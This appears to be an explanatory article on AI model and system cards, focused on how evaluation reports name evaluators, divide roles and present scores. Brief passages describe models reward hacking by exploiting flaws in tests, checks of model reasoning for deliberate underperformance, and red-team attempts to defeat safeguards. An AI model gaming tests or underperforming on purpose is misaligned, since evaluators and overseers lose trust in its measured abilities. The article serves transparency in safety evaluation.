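# Naming evaluators and formatting results in AI capability and safety evaluation reports

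## Evaluation reports, model cards and system cards

An AI evaluation report describes how someone tested an artificial intelligence system and what they found. Most come from the companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company normally publishes one when it releases a new model, and calls it a "model card" or "system card". Outside organisations also test models and, depending on their contracts, either publish the findings themselves or give them to the developer, which summarises them in its own document.

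The basic unit of all these documents is the *evaluation*, a test or measurement of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do.

### Tests, red teams and audits

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Developers run it because a model that can fix a failed virus experiment could help someone make a weapon as well as a vaccine.

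A score depends on the harness and elicitation as well as the model. The *harness* is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model carries out a test, and a poorly designed one can hide what the model is able to do. When Anthropic had expert teams work on biology problems with its model Mythos 5.2, the teams ran into operational trouble, which the company attributed more to its product and tools than to the model (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Elicitation* is the effort a tester makes to draw out a model's strongest performance. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) that extra training, or prompting a model to reason step by step, could produce jumps in capability from the same base model. A reader therefore can't tell from a poor score alone whether the model is weak or the testing was half-hearted.

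*Safeguards* are the measures a developer uses to keep a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse and limiting who gets access. A safeguard test checks whether they work. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and advice on illegal acts, then used human reviewers and automatic classifiers to measure how often the model produced them.

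A model may be able to do something and still refuse, so its capability and safeguard results can point in opposite directions. For this reason, developers often test several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, distinguishes the final model from a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Test conditions also affect what a result means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, working as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. That test excluded the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so the result does not describe the product as deployed.

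Red teaming is a looser form of evaluation. OpenAI borrowed a definition of it as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" by people who adopt an attacker's mindset. Starting in August 2022, the company recruited more than 50 outside experts from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and law to probe early versions of GPT-4. Red teaming produces findings more than scores, and the findings depend on who does the testing. OpenAI acknowledged that its recruits typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, and that this selection probably influenced how they probed the model's politics and values.

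An *audit* is a wider check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, usually by an outsider, and it may draw on evaluations. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) carried out a small audit in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the chemical and biological sections of reports on three models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) with STREAM, a published reporting checklist. Two analysts judged most of the evaluations independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object. Developers use "audit" more loosely. The "automated behavioral audit" in the Mythos Preview card is a set of measurements that Anthropic made of its own model, so by this definition it is an evaluation.

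### From transcript to headline

A test produces transcripts, which record everything the model received, wrote and did. A grader then scores each transcript. The grader may be a person, a program with an answer key, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output.

A score doesn't show how a model succeeded or failed. Two models can both score zero on a task, one because it refused and the other because it made mistakes. A model can also get full marks by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking, or because the question was in its training data, which they call contamination. Anthropic discusses both in the Mythos Preview card and uses excerpts to restore some of the missing detail, including examples of the model falling short of the company's own researchers. But excerpts may not be representative, because somebody chose them. OpenAI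 described the examples in its GPT-4 card as "cherry picked".

The exact format of a test can decide the finding. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test on o3 as ordinary multiple choice, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so o3 looked no better at virology. SecureBio's recommended version is much harder because the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, as Reed and colleagues point out, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier test may have hit its ceiling. OpenAI's report did state which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but a reader who saw only the two 59% scores would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no improvement on o1.

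Company staff combine scores from many tests and several versions of the model into a judgement about risk. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, and included their results in its overall assessment. It concluded that catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". Nobody can trace a verdict like that back to any one tester's finding. It is also hard to know what would have changed it. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave concrete conditions under which its conclusion about capability would have been false. Well over a year later, Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the biology results for Mythos 5.2, which were higher than before but still below the company's threshold. He could not tell what number would have crossed it.

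Mistakes can also enter when the public document is written. The day after it published the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, needed similar corrections within two days. The company fixed model names on several figures, corrected the effort setting listed for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark, and added a note that an outside organisation had contributed to a virology evaluation. These errors are small, and we know of them because Anthropic publishes a changelog. They show that a card can misreport an outside evaluator's findings or fail to mention that the evaluator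 took part.

Omissions are harder to spot. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave labelled margins of error for the virology test but no human scores for comparison, while the o3 and Claude 4 reports gave human scores but no labelled margins of error. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests, the model beat the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the rest. The added scores change how the chart reads, but the virology comparison is imperfect because the human scores came from the harder version of the test and the model's from the easier one.

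A long card usually opens with a summary that condenses its contents further. In the summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic supports its judgement about the model's ability to do AI research with a single sentence: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." The sentence does not identify the tester or the test, or include a score.

The last format is the headline. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) reduced the Mythos Preview results to "leads 17 of 18 published comparisons", with a median lead of 13.1 points where the model was ahead. It added that every figure came from Anthropic and that nobody had independently verified them. But the tally counts narrow and wide leads equally, and it includes only the rivals that Anthropic chose to list. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) instead led with the 20 hours of psychiatry that Anthropic had arranged for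 the model, although the psychiatrist's assessment fills about three pages of a 244-page card.

### Where the documents came from

Model cards were originally much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper for a January 2019 conference on fairness and accountability, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They were concerned about bias, because researchers had found that commercial face recognition products already in use made more errors on darker-skinned women. The proposed card has nine sections and therefore asks for results broken down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex together.

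| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, training approach, licence, contact |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses the model does not suit |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, treatment of uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing |
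| Training data | The same where possible, otherwise basic distributions |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations, worrying uses |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice for users |

The first field in a model card is for the person or organisation that developed the model, partly so that readers can infer possible conflicts of interest. There is no field for whoever ran the tests. This was probably a natural omission in 2018, since the developer and the tester were usually the same people. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they listed third-party auditing as a separate tool to use alongside model cards.

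System cards extended model cards to cover the model's surroundings. Meta used the term in February 2022. OpenAI cited Meta's work, its own risk document for the image generator DALL·E 2 and the original model card proposal as inspirations for the GPT-4 system card. That card also covers use policies, access controls and monitoring, and runs to 60 pages according to *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Later in 2023, OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* applied the same pattern to the model's ability to interpret images and added lessons from an early trial with an organisation that serves blind people.

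Card lengths then diverged. The Claude 3.5 card of June 2024 had 6 pages, and the Mythos Preview card of April 2026 had more than 200, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card of June 2026 had 319, and even a dedicated reviewer admitted to skipping parts of it (*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Google now divides its reporting between two documents. Gemini 4 Argon came out in autumn 2026 with a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

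The terms *model card* and *system card* have no fixed meanings, and many writers treat them as synonyms. In general, a model card is a developer's public document on a model, while a system card also covers the model's safeguards and product setting. Both include test results. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, so a filter that screens its output belongs to the system. The draft leaves out whole systems because documentation practice at that level is less mature, although the longest and most closely read documents in the field are system cards.

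### Who reads them, and for what

The developer is the first reader of its own documentation. Amironesei and Dunietz note that writing documentation gathers information that would otherwise stay scattered among teams. Documentation can also inform major decisions. For example, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release after tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

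Regulators and legislators read the cards to learn how a system can fail, and sometimes receive documents that the public does not. Buyers want to know whether a model suits their purpose and complies with their policies. There is some evidence that cards influence this kind of choice. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, though downloading a model is very different from deciding that it is safe.

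Researchers read these reports to examine the methods and to argue with the conclusions. Mowshowitz, for example, rejected Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the company's threshold for speeding up AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI was making such work inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate concerned a different internal model, which he judged reasonably close in ability, so the dispute depends on details that few readers outside the company can check.

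Model cards serve the public worst. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than those people, and this concern has grown as the cards have become longer. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project has turned the documents into trading cards so that people can compare the safety evidence and see what is missing.

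Many model and system cards omit or scatter the information needed to compare results better. If a developer, an outside laboratory, hired experts and a grading program all contributed to one number, whom should the report name, and for which part of the work? How should it present the result so that a reader who never sees the transcripts can interpret it, check it and compare it with other results?

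## Who counts as the evaluator of a result

Several parties usually share the work behind a published score. An *evaluator* is any person, organisation or program that does part of that work, and *attribution* means stating in the report who did which part.

### Seven roles behind one score

Producing a published evaluation result involves seven roles. Someone designs the test and decides what counts as a right answer. Someone runs it on the model, and a person or program grades the responses. Someone interprets the scores, usually by comparing them with a threshold or with human performance. Someone writes the text, someone approves it for publication, and someone pays for the work. A developer that writes its own questions and tests its own model may fill all seven roles.

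Both developers and SecureBio run SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), so either can be the evaluator of a VCT result. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 0.574 (57.4%). That same month, SecureBio had a week's access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the later one scored 52.0%.

| Role | Claude Mythos Preview, 57.4% | GPT-5.5 before release, 52.0% |
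|---|---|---|
| Designed the test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety |
| Ran it | Anthropic | SecureBio, with access from OpenAI |
| Graded the answers | An answer key | An answer key |
| Interpreted the score | Anthropic | SecureBio |
| Wrote the text | Anthropic | SecureBio |
| Approved the text | Not stated with the score | Not stated with the score |
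| Paid | Not stated with the score | Not stated with the score |

Anthropic needed two attempts at even the first row. In April it credited the test to SecureBio alone, and it later added the Center for AI Safety as a contributor in its Mythos 5 card.

Every score a test produces depends on its designer's judgement. For example, SecureBio's BioTIER test measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests and answers harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts. SecureBio counts a prompt as high-risk if it thinks a model should refuse it, and someone who drew the line elsewhere would get a different percentage from the same responses.

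Anyone who alters a test designs part of it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers used only the VCT questions that don't need images. They counted 279 questions, excluded 172, and told readers not to treat the score as performance on the full test. SecureBio counts 322 questions and also publishes scores for a text-only subset. Because the totals differ, it is unclear whether the two subsets match.

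Whoever runs the test makes other choices that affect the score. Anthropic tested several versions of Mythos Preview, gave it search and research tools for knowledge tests, and reported the highest score that any version reached. SecureBio scored a single version of GPT-5.5 over at least ten passes through the test. Mythos Preview's 57.4% and GPT-5.5's 52.0% therefore don't show that Mythos Preview is better at virology. SecureBio could also truthfully write that GPT-5.5 had beaten every leading model it had tested, despite Anthropic's higher figure, because it compared only its own runs.

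Running a test can introduce errors that its designer doesn't know about. Anthropic later discovered that failed tool calls had slightly affected its biology scores for another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and published revised scores.

Interpreting a result is separate from grading it, and the interpretation can override the grade. Anthropic developed two longer virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. It reported that Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of them, down from 0.81 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the scoring rubric rewards, and did not treat it as a real loss of ability. That interpretation may well be right, but a report should attribute it to Anthropic separately from the score.

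### First-party and third-party work

In a *first-party evaluation*, the system's developer does the testing, and in a *third-party evaluation*, a separate organisation does. These labels become awkward when one organisation creates the test and another runs it. Anthropic's VCT result comes from a first-party run of a third-party test, so calling it "SecureBio's evaluation" would wrongly suggest that SecureBio obtained the number.

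Some results are even harder to attribute to a single evaluator. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied Anthropic with a task in which a model predicts how well RNA sequences work and designs better ones. Anthropic ran eight attempts per model and sent the outputs to Dyno, which graded them against the same rubric it had used for 57 human participants. Dyno had not published the sequences, so the models could not have seen them in training. Dyno's grading is a real check on Anthropic, but Anthropic decided how many attempts to run, set the thresholds for concern and wrote up the results.

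*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three ways OpenAI uses outsiders. One is *independent evaluation*, in which an outside team applies its own methods and reaches its own finding. For GPT-5, this included SecureBio's VCT and METR's test of how long a task the model could complete. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's written reasoning to check for deliberate underperformance. A developer can then claim that a separate organisation reached the finding by its own method on a particular version of the model, but it needs further evidence to extend the finding to the released product. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with biological content filters switched off, so it drew no clear conclusion about how accurately the deployed model would refuse requests.

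In a *methodology review*, outsiders examine how the developer tested the model. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, its family of models that anyone can download and modify. The company had trained versions of these models to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat that work, so the reviewers spent several weeks studying the methods and results. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The reviewers count as evaluators because they contributed to the design, through advice that changed the final training process. But OpenAI can claim only that they reviewed its method, not that they obtained the result.

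OpenAI's remaining form is *expert probing*, in which specialists try the model on problems from their own field. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a version that would not refuse harmful requests. They scored how much it could help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI can therefore claim that a panel of specialists judged the model useful to a certain degree. The scores don't measure how much a novice would gain, because the experts could only estimate that.

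The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside work by purpose instead. The Forum is an association of AI developers, and the first purpose it lists is *confirmation*, or checking work that the developer has already done. There are several ways to do this:

- **Replication:** Outsiders rerun the developer's test. If they get a consistent result, the developer can claim that another party reproduced it, though not that the test measured the right thing. Replication needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, which outsiders often struggle to get.
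- **Methodology review:** Outsiders judge whether the test measures what it should. They can't catch mistakes that happen only during a run, such as the failed tool calls in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8.
- **Holistic review:** Outsiders follow the developer's argument from test results to a conclusion about safety. They can find that the reasoning holds, but they are relying on documents that describe how safeguards should work and may not reflect how they do.

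The second purpose is *robustness*, which means checking whether a safety claim survives a different method. This includes open-ended assessment, which is close to OpenAI's independent evaluation, and adversarial testing, where outsiders try to defeat the safeguards. If the testers fail, the developer can claim only that these people did not break the safeguards in the time they had.

The third purpose is *supplementation*, in which outsiders lend expertise or staff to the developer's own assessment. The developer can credit their help but should not present it as an outside check.

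The Forum also allows the developer's own employees to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original testing. These employees may find things that the original team missed, but their work is still a first-party evaluation, and describing it only as "independent" would hide that.

In its summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that external testing by METR was "consistent with" its own conclusion that the model remained well below the company's human engineers. This wording is weaker than saying that METR had reached the same conclusion.

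### When outsiders test and insiders judge

According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, outside groups chose how to test Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google DeepMind judged what they found. This was almost the reverse of Anthropic's arrangement with Dyno. The groups included civil society and commercial organisations, which Google DeepMind did not name. Their methods ranged from probing by hand to automated tests, and at least one group had continuous access for more than three weeks, with safety filters disabled.

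The groups gave Google DeepMind their analyses, raw data and test materials. Company experts then reviewed the model's responses, rated how harmful they were and wrote the reports. The company also paid the groups for their time.

The outside groups were evaluators, since they designed and ran tests, but Google DeepMind staff assigned the published severity ratings. If a group had obtained an alarming response and staff had rated it as minor, the rating would reflect only the staff's opinion. An accurate attribution would be "outside groups obtained these responses, and Google DeepMind rated their severity". Calling the whole exercise an external evaluation would attribute ratings to the groups that they may not agree with.

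Similarly, an outside organisation may design, run, grade and interpret a test while the developer writes the summary that most people read. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked evaluators to check its summaries of their findings for factual accuracy, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the company had the final say over what went into the system card.

### Language models as graders

An LLM judge also counts as an evaluator. The psychiatrist who assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic also designed an automated test of psychological defences, such as denial and rationalisation. The test had 400 trials meant to provoke a defensive response and 75 controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses using a clinical rubric. Anthropic reported that 2% of Mythos Preview's responses were defensive, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for Claude Opus 4.

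Calling these a psychiatrist's findings without mentioning the judge would be misleading, because the psychiatrist designed the test but Sonnet 4.6 classified the responses as defensive or not. Another model, or the same model with different instructions, might have produced different percentages from the same responses. The attribution should include the judge's exact version, prompt and rubric, and any human check of its scores. In its account of this test, Anthropic gives the version but not the prompt, and doesn't say whether a clinician checked any of the scores. That information would have been useful because Anthropic made both the judge and every model it graded.

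Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic identifies a judge only as a "Claude-based auditor", without giving the version. Anthropic used it to estimate whether models had memorised the answers to SWE-bench, a set of programming problems. The auditor compared each model's solution with the official one and assigned a probability of memorisation. Anthropic then recalculated the scores at every possible cut-off for that probability. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over Opus 4.6 at all of them, so the result depends less on the choice of cut-off. It could still be wrong if the auditor missed some kinds of memorisation, although Anthropic also ran a simpler check for copied comments.

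Outside evaluators can be just as vague. SecureBio asked GPT-5.5 to plan a protein design project. Its description of the scoring method, a "model-graded rubric", doesn't name the grading model.

A complete attribution includes both the judge model and the people or organisation that chose it, wrote its instructions and accepted its scores.

### Experts as observers

An *observer* is an evaluator whose own perception or judgement of a system's behaviour is the result. The psychiatrist was an observer during the sessions with Mythos Preview. In its account of the sessions, Anthropic identifies this person only as an "external psychiatrist" and a "clinical psychiatrist", without giving a name, institution or length of experience.

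Anthropic disclosed more about the method. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which focuses on unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts, and held thirty-minute sessions with an early version of the model three or four times a week. Anthropic grouped the sessions into blocks of four to six hours, and the model could refer back to earlier conversation only within a block. The psychiatrist concluded that the model had a "relatively healthy neurotic organization".

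A finding like this has no answer key, so it depends partly on the observer. A clinician from another school might ask different questions and recognise different patterns. The observer can also affect the model's behaviour. The psychiatrist found the model "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word", which suggests that Claude might have behaved somewhat differently with another therapist.

It's also hard to tell who is speaking in this part of the card. Anthropic describes the psychiatrist's findings in the third person and then lists what "we might expect" from the model in real use, including that it will function well while carrying "internalized distress". "We" could mean Anthropic, the psychiatrist or both. The section on Eleos AI Research is much clearer because Anthropic names the organisation and prints a summary in Eleos's own voice, based on 259 manual interviews with two versions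 of the model.

Identifying an evaluator vaguely makes it easier for details to change when others repeat the result. Workroom Productions, a site for software testers, calls the assessment "an analysis by a psychologist", but the evaluator belongs to a different profession.

A report can usefully describe an observer without naming them. SecureBio had three of its staff with PhDs talk to GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours in total. It lists their fields and their combined 36 years of laboratory experience. It also reports that the model often refused questions in two of the experts' own areas of virology, but gave consistently strong answers on topics outside virology. Readers can tell from these details that the experts had less opportunity to test the model in the areas two of them knew best.

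An evaluator's field of expertise matters because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Several of the biologists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic found it most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, and one of them warned that this might be because they were less able to spot its errors there.

The choice of observers can also affect a formal decision. Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate how much Mythos Preview could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have treated ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign that the model might be able to help create novel weapons. Nobody gave a 4, and the median was 2. A panel with different specialisms might have given different ratings, but Anthropic describes the experts only by profession and general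 expertise.

Observers can work for the developer too. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its senior researchers, and attributed this judgement to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was progressing. The company admitted that the basis for the judgement was hard to explain to outsiders. It also surveyed 18 people, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall if it discussed the question further with respondents. Because Anthropic attributed the main conclusion to one officer instead of writing "we believe", readers at least know whose judgement to question.

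### How precisely a report identifies someone

A report can identify each party at one of five levels.

| Level | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The kind of person or organisation | The external psychiatrist for Mythos Preview |
| Organisation | The institution | Eleos AI Research |
| Team | The group within an institution | OpenAI's Preparedness Team, which SecureBio thanked for access |
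| Individual | A person, by name or by a post that only one person holds | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Signature | A named person who formally accepts responsibility for a statement | A financial auditor's signed opinion |

How specifically a report should identify an evaluator can depend on the evaluator's role. For a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, the name of the organisation that ran it may be enough. An observer's report needs more, because the reader has to judge the observer as well as the result. A name alone may not help much with that. For example, SecureBio's unnamed experts are easier to assess than a named person with no stated qualifications would be.

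Listing someone as a tester shows that they took part, but they may disagree with the developer's conclusions. A tester who signs a statement takes responsibility for it, so the report needs to make clear whether they are vouching for their own test results or for the developer's verdict on the model.

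## Naming the organisation that did the evaluation

Developers have changed how they name outside evaluators within a year. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about outside testing before release. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, repeated the comparison with newer models and added the French company Mistral. It uses evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

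### Which developers name their evaluators

| Developer | Late 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Claude Opus 4.7: UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: nine organisations | GPT-5.5: seven organisations |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: a description without names | Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
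| Meta | Llama 4: no mention | Muse Spark: eight organisations |
| xAI | Grok 4: outside testing, no names | Grok 4.1: no mention |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: a Chinese state-linked academy | GLM-5: no outside testing commissioned |
| DeepSeek | R1: no mention | V4: no mention |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: no mention | Qwen 3.5 Max: no mention |
| Mistral | Not in the comparison | Mistral Large 3: no mention |

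Three of eight developers named an outside evaluator in the earlier comparison, and four of nine did in the later one. Meta changed the most, from not mentioning outside testing to naming eight evaluators. Google DeepMind named none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it introduced the three with "including", so there may have been others.

xAI and Z.ai went the other way. xAI had told the Institute that outsiders tested Grok 4, and that at least one of them had access for more than five weeks, but it named nobody. It did not answer the 2026 survey, and the Institute found nothing about outside testers in the card for Grok 4.1. Z.ai had named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry, as the tester of "general safety issues" in GLM-4.6. For GLM-5, it replied that it had commissioned no outside testing. The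 survey question covered only organisations without financial or governance ties to the company, so Z.ai's answer doesn't rule out a test by a body with closer links to it.

Evaluators' names belong in the system card, beside the results. Google DeepMind gave its three names in answer to the Institute's survey, which is also where xAI had disclosed that it used outside testers. But a company can skip the next survey, as xAI did, and few readers of a system card will look for its evaluators in the appendix to another organisation's index.

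Anthropic usually names its evaluators, but in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 it cited "external testing" without saying who did it.

When a developer mentions no outside evaluator, readers can't tell whether it had none or didn't disclose it. The EvalEval Coalition sensibly treats an empty field in *Evaluation Cards*, its public collection of AI test results, as "a claim not made". By that rule, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and now xAI have made no claim about outside testing, and it would be a mistake to report that they had none.

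A list of names also doesn't properly attribute the work if it leaves the roles unclear. Meta matched four of its eight evaluators to a subject. Scale AI, for example, tested whether Muse Spark resisted harmful requests, and Irregular tested its cybersecurity skills. But Meta gave the other four (Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design) a joint description covering everything from threat modelling and experimental design to interpreting results, so readers can't tell which of them designed a test and which only commented on one. Google DeepMind listed three names and four areas of risk without connecting them.

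OpenAI handled a similar problem better. It told the Institute that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it, because METR was short of capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. Without that explanation, readers could have assumed from METR's name on the list that it had tested the model.

All these organisations tested models themselves. The Institute also looked for outside experts who had checked a developer's own dangerous-capability tests, but found no mention of any for the models it covered from the nine companies. It warns that it can't verify what companies disclose and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

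### What the Audit Cards study found

Besides the organisation's name, a reader may also want to know what its staff are qualified to judge and who paid them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied how often evaluation reports include this context and turned their findings into a reporting template. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, including a developer's own.

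The starting point was 25 earlier papers on evaluation, auditing and transparency. Each paper scored 2 for an item if reporting that item was a central argument, 1 if it was a minor one, and 0 if the paper never raised it. Reporting the auditors' identity was a central argument in 13 papers and a minor one in five. Fewer papers dealt with the auditors' access to the model (12) or with "integrity" (11), which covers the selection of auditors, their pay and conflicts of interest.

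The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports published between October 2023 and February 2025. For each item, a report got 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed it and justifying that choice.

| Item | Average score (0 to 2) | Reports with any information | Reports with full marks |
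|---|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 | 18 | 8 |
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 | 20 | 5 |
| How it worked | 1.15 | 20 | 3 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 | 18 | 4 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | 18 | 4 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 | 12 | 3 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 | 12 | 0 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 7 | 0 |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 3 | 0 |

The average across all nine items was 0.86. Twelve reports gave some information about the auditors' expertise, but only three covered their background, such as their track record or perspectives.

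Those three were all developers' own papers: Cohere's on Aya, Meta's on Llama 3 and Google's on Gemini 1.5. Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators and government institutes, and none of these got full marks for auditor identity. They averaged 0.57 on that item, against 0.85 for the developers. One METR report and one from the UK institute scored zero, although both organisations published under their own names. The 0.75 average therefore measures how much readers could learn about the evaluators' qualifications and outlook, not how many reports named an evaluator.

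The results for integrity are worse. Only three reports had any information, and again all were by developers. They mostly described the people who supplied human scores for comparison and included little about the team doing the evaluation. All seven outside reports scored zero. Readers could tell which organisation wrote each one, but the reports contained nothing about how it got the job or who paid.

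These averages are rough. On a three-point scale, a passing mention of staff credentials and a solid paragraph about them can both score 1. The researchers chose the 20 reports for their focus on advanced models, and only about ten organisations produced them. Google's four reports averaged from 0.56 to 1.44, so the choice of document makes a large difference even within one company. Raising one report's score on an item by one point would raise that item's average by 0.05. The published average of 0.56 for assumptions also seems to be an arithmetic error, because the individual scores average 0.60. The main finding still holds, because the gap between 1.25 for scope and 0.15 for integrity is far too wide to be an accident of scoring. But the gap between auditor identity and justification, for example, could shrink a good deal with a different sample. The study also predates every system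 card from 2026.

Staufer and colleagues next checked whether 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, covered each item. Eleven required or recommended information about who the auditors were, eight covered integrity and two covered access. Among the six sets of official regulations, only the EU's required or recommended identifying the auditors. Five of the six company policies did, including Google DeepMind's, but Google DeepMind did not name the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro later that year.

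Finally, they interviewed ten people who design, run, write up or study evaluations, and left out two whose interviews were off the record. Three of the remaining eight indicated that people currently judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of past work. An interviewee at an AI company said that reports include so little about evaluators because authors run out of time or believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

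### The argument for naming

Readers judge a result partly by the competence and interests of its source, so they need to know which organisation did the evaluation. A named organisation can also answer questions about its work and faces consequences if it gets something wrong.

The interviews support the first premise as a description of how people behave, though there were only three interviewees. This behaviour is also reasonable, because readers often have too little detail to judge a test on its method alone. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about the evaluators' access and resources.

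An evaluator's interests also matter. OpenAI's nine evaluators for GPT-5 included the red team of Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A reader may want to treat that team's findings differently from those of a government institute, though the shareholding doesn't make them wrong. The Future of Life Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and one indicator in its index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Readers who know this can decide how much weight to give the Institute's grades.

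One objection is that readers can trust a famous name instead of scrutinising the result. Someone who sees METR or the UK AI Security Institute beside a number may not ask which harness produced it. Evaluators may become complacent too. The low scores of well-known outside evaluators in the Audit Cards study are consistent with this worry but don't prove it.

Publishing the method along with the evaluator's name is better than removing the name. Removing it wouldn't make readers examine the method, and it would leave them with the developer's name, which is usually more famous and belongs to the party with the most to gain.

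The source of a result would still matter even if the report fully described the method. Anthropic could not have described the failed tool calls in its tests of Claude Opus 4.8, because it didn't yet know about them. Readers can only guess how likely such errors are, and the tester's record is one of the few pieces of evidence they have.

The second premise, that readers need the name, is too strong. A reader who has never heard of Dreadnode or Vaultis learns almost nothing from seeing those names on a list, and would learn more from two sentences about their staff and clients. Staufer and colleagues accept that a report can describe auditors' backgrounds in anonymous, aggregated form if privacy is a concern.

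However, a description requires the reader to trust whoever wrote it. A name lets the reader look for what the description leaves out. The Institute found no statement from Meta about its evaluators' financial or governance ties. But because Meta named Scale AI, anyone can find out that Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

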